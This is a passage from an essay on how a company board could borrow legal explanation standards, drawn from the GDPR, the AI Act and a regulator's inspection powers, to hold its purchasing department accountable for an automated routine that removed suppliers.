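None of these rights was written for a board that wants to understand its own department. The GDPR protects natural persons, so a supplier that is a company can't rely on it either, and choosing suppliers isn't a high-risk use under Annex III. The board doesn't need such rights, because it can normally order the department to explain itself. The question is whether the board would do well to borrow the legal standards.

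The requirement to describe the procedure "actually applied" is worth borrowing because it rules out a reason that somebody made up later. The requirement to be intelligible is also worth borrowing because it rules out handing the directors the department's full log instead of an explanation, though the board's auditor would still need the log to check the explanation.

The Court's remark about counterfactuals is a less suitable standard. It concerns changes to the customer's own personal data. The board's equivalent would be a report on how different price and delivery scores would have changed the result. Such a report could be accurate and intelligible and still shift responsibility onto the supplier, because it could leave out the cut-off.

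Laws about individual decisions also tend to address one decision at a time, and Huang and Grote assume for simplicity that a single model makes it without human involvement. In the purchasing department, the outcome depended on a scoring rule, a routine and a vote, and the same routine may have removed other suppliers. The supplier may care only about its own case, but the board should also want to know how many suppliers would have stayed at 65, and it can't learn that from an explanation of one removal.

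A regulator's power is a closer legal model. The July 2026 amendment lets the European Commission's AI Office order the operators it supervises to explain their AI systems, give it access to them, and keep the data and documents needed to check compliance. The office can fine operators that supply misleading information. A board could similarly require its department to save its settings, messages and model versions, because nobody could replay the quarter later without them.

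The burden of proof should also differ. Someone who contests an automated decision usually has to find the mistake. When the question is whether to use a system at all, Huang and Grote place the burden on its developers and the institution that uses it, and a board can likewise place it on its department. It could require the manager to show, before the next quarter begins, which suppliers the routine would remove and why having short lists justifies losing them. Whoever then approved the list would have to give a reason for dropping each supplier.
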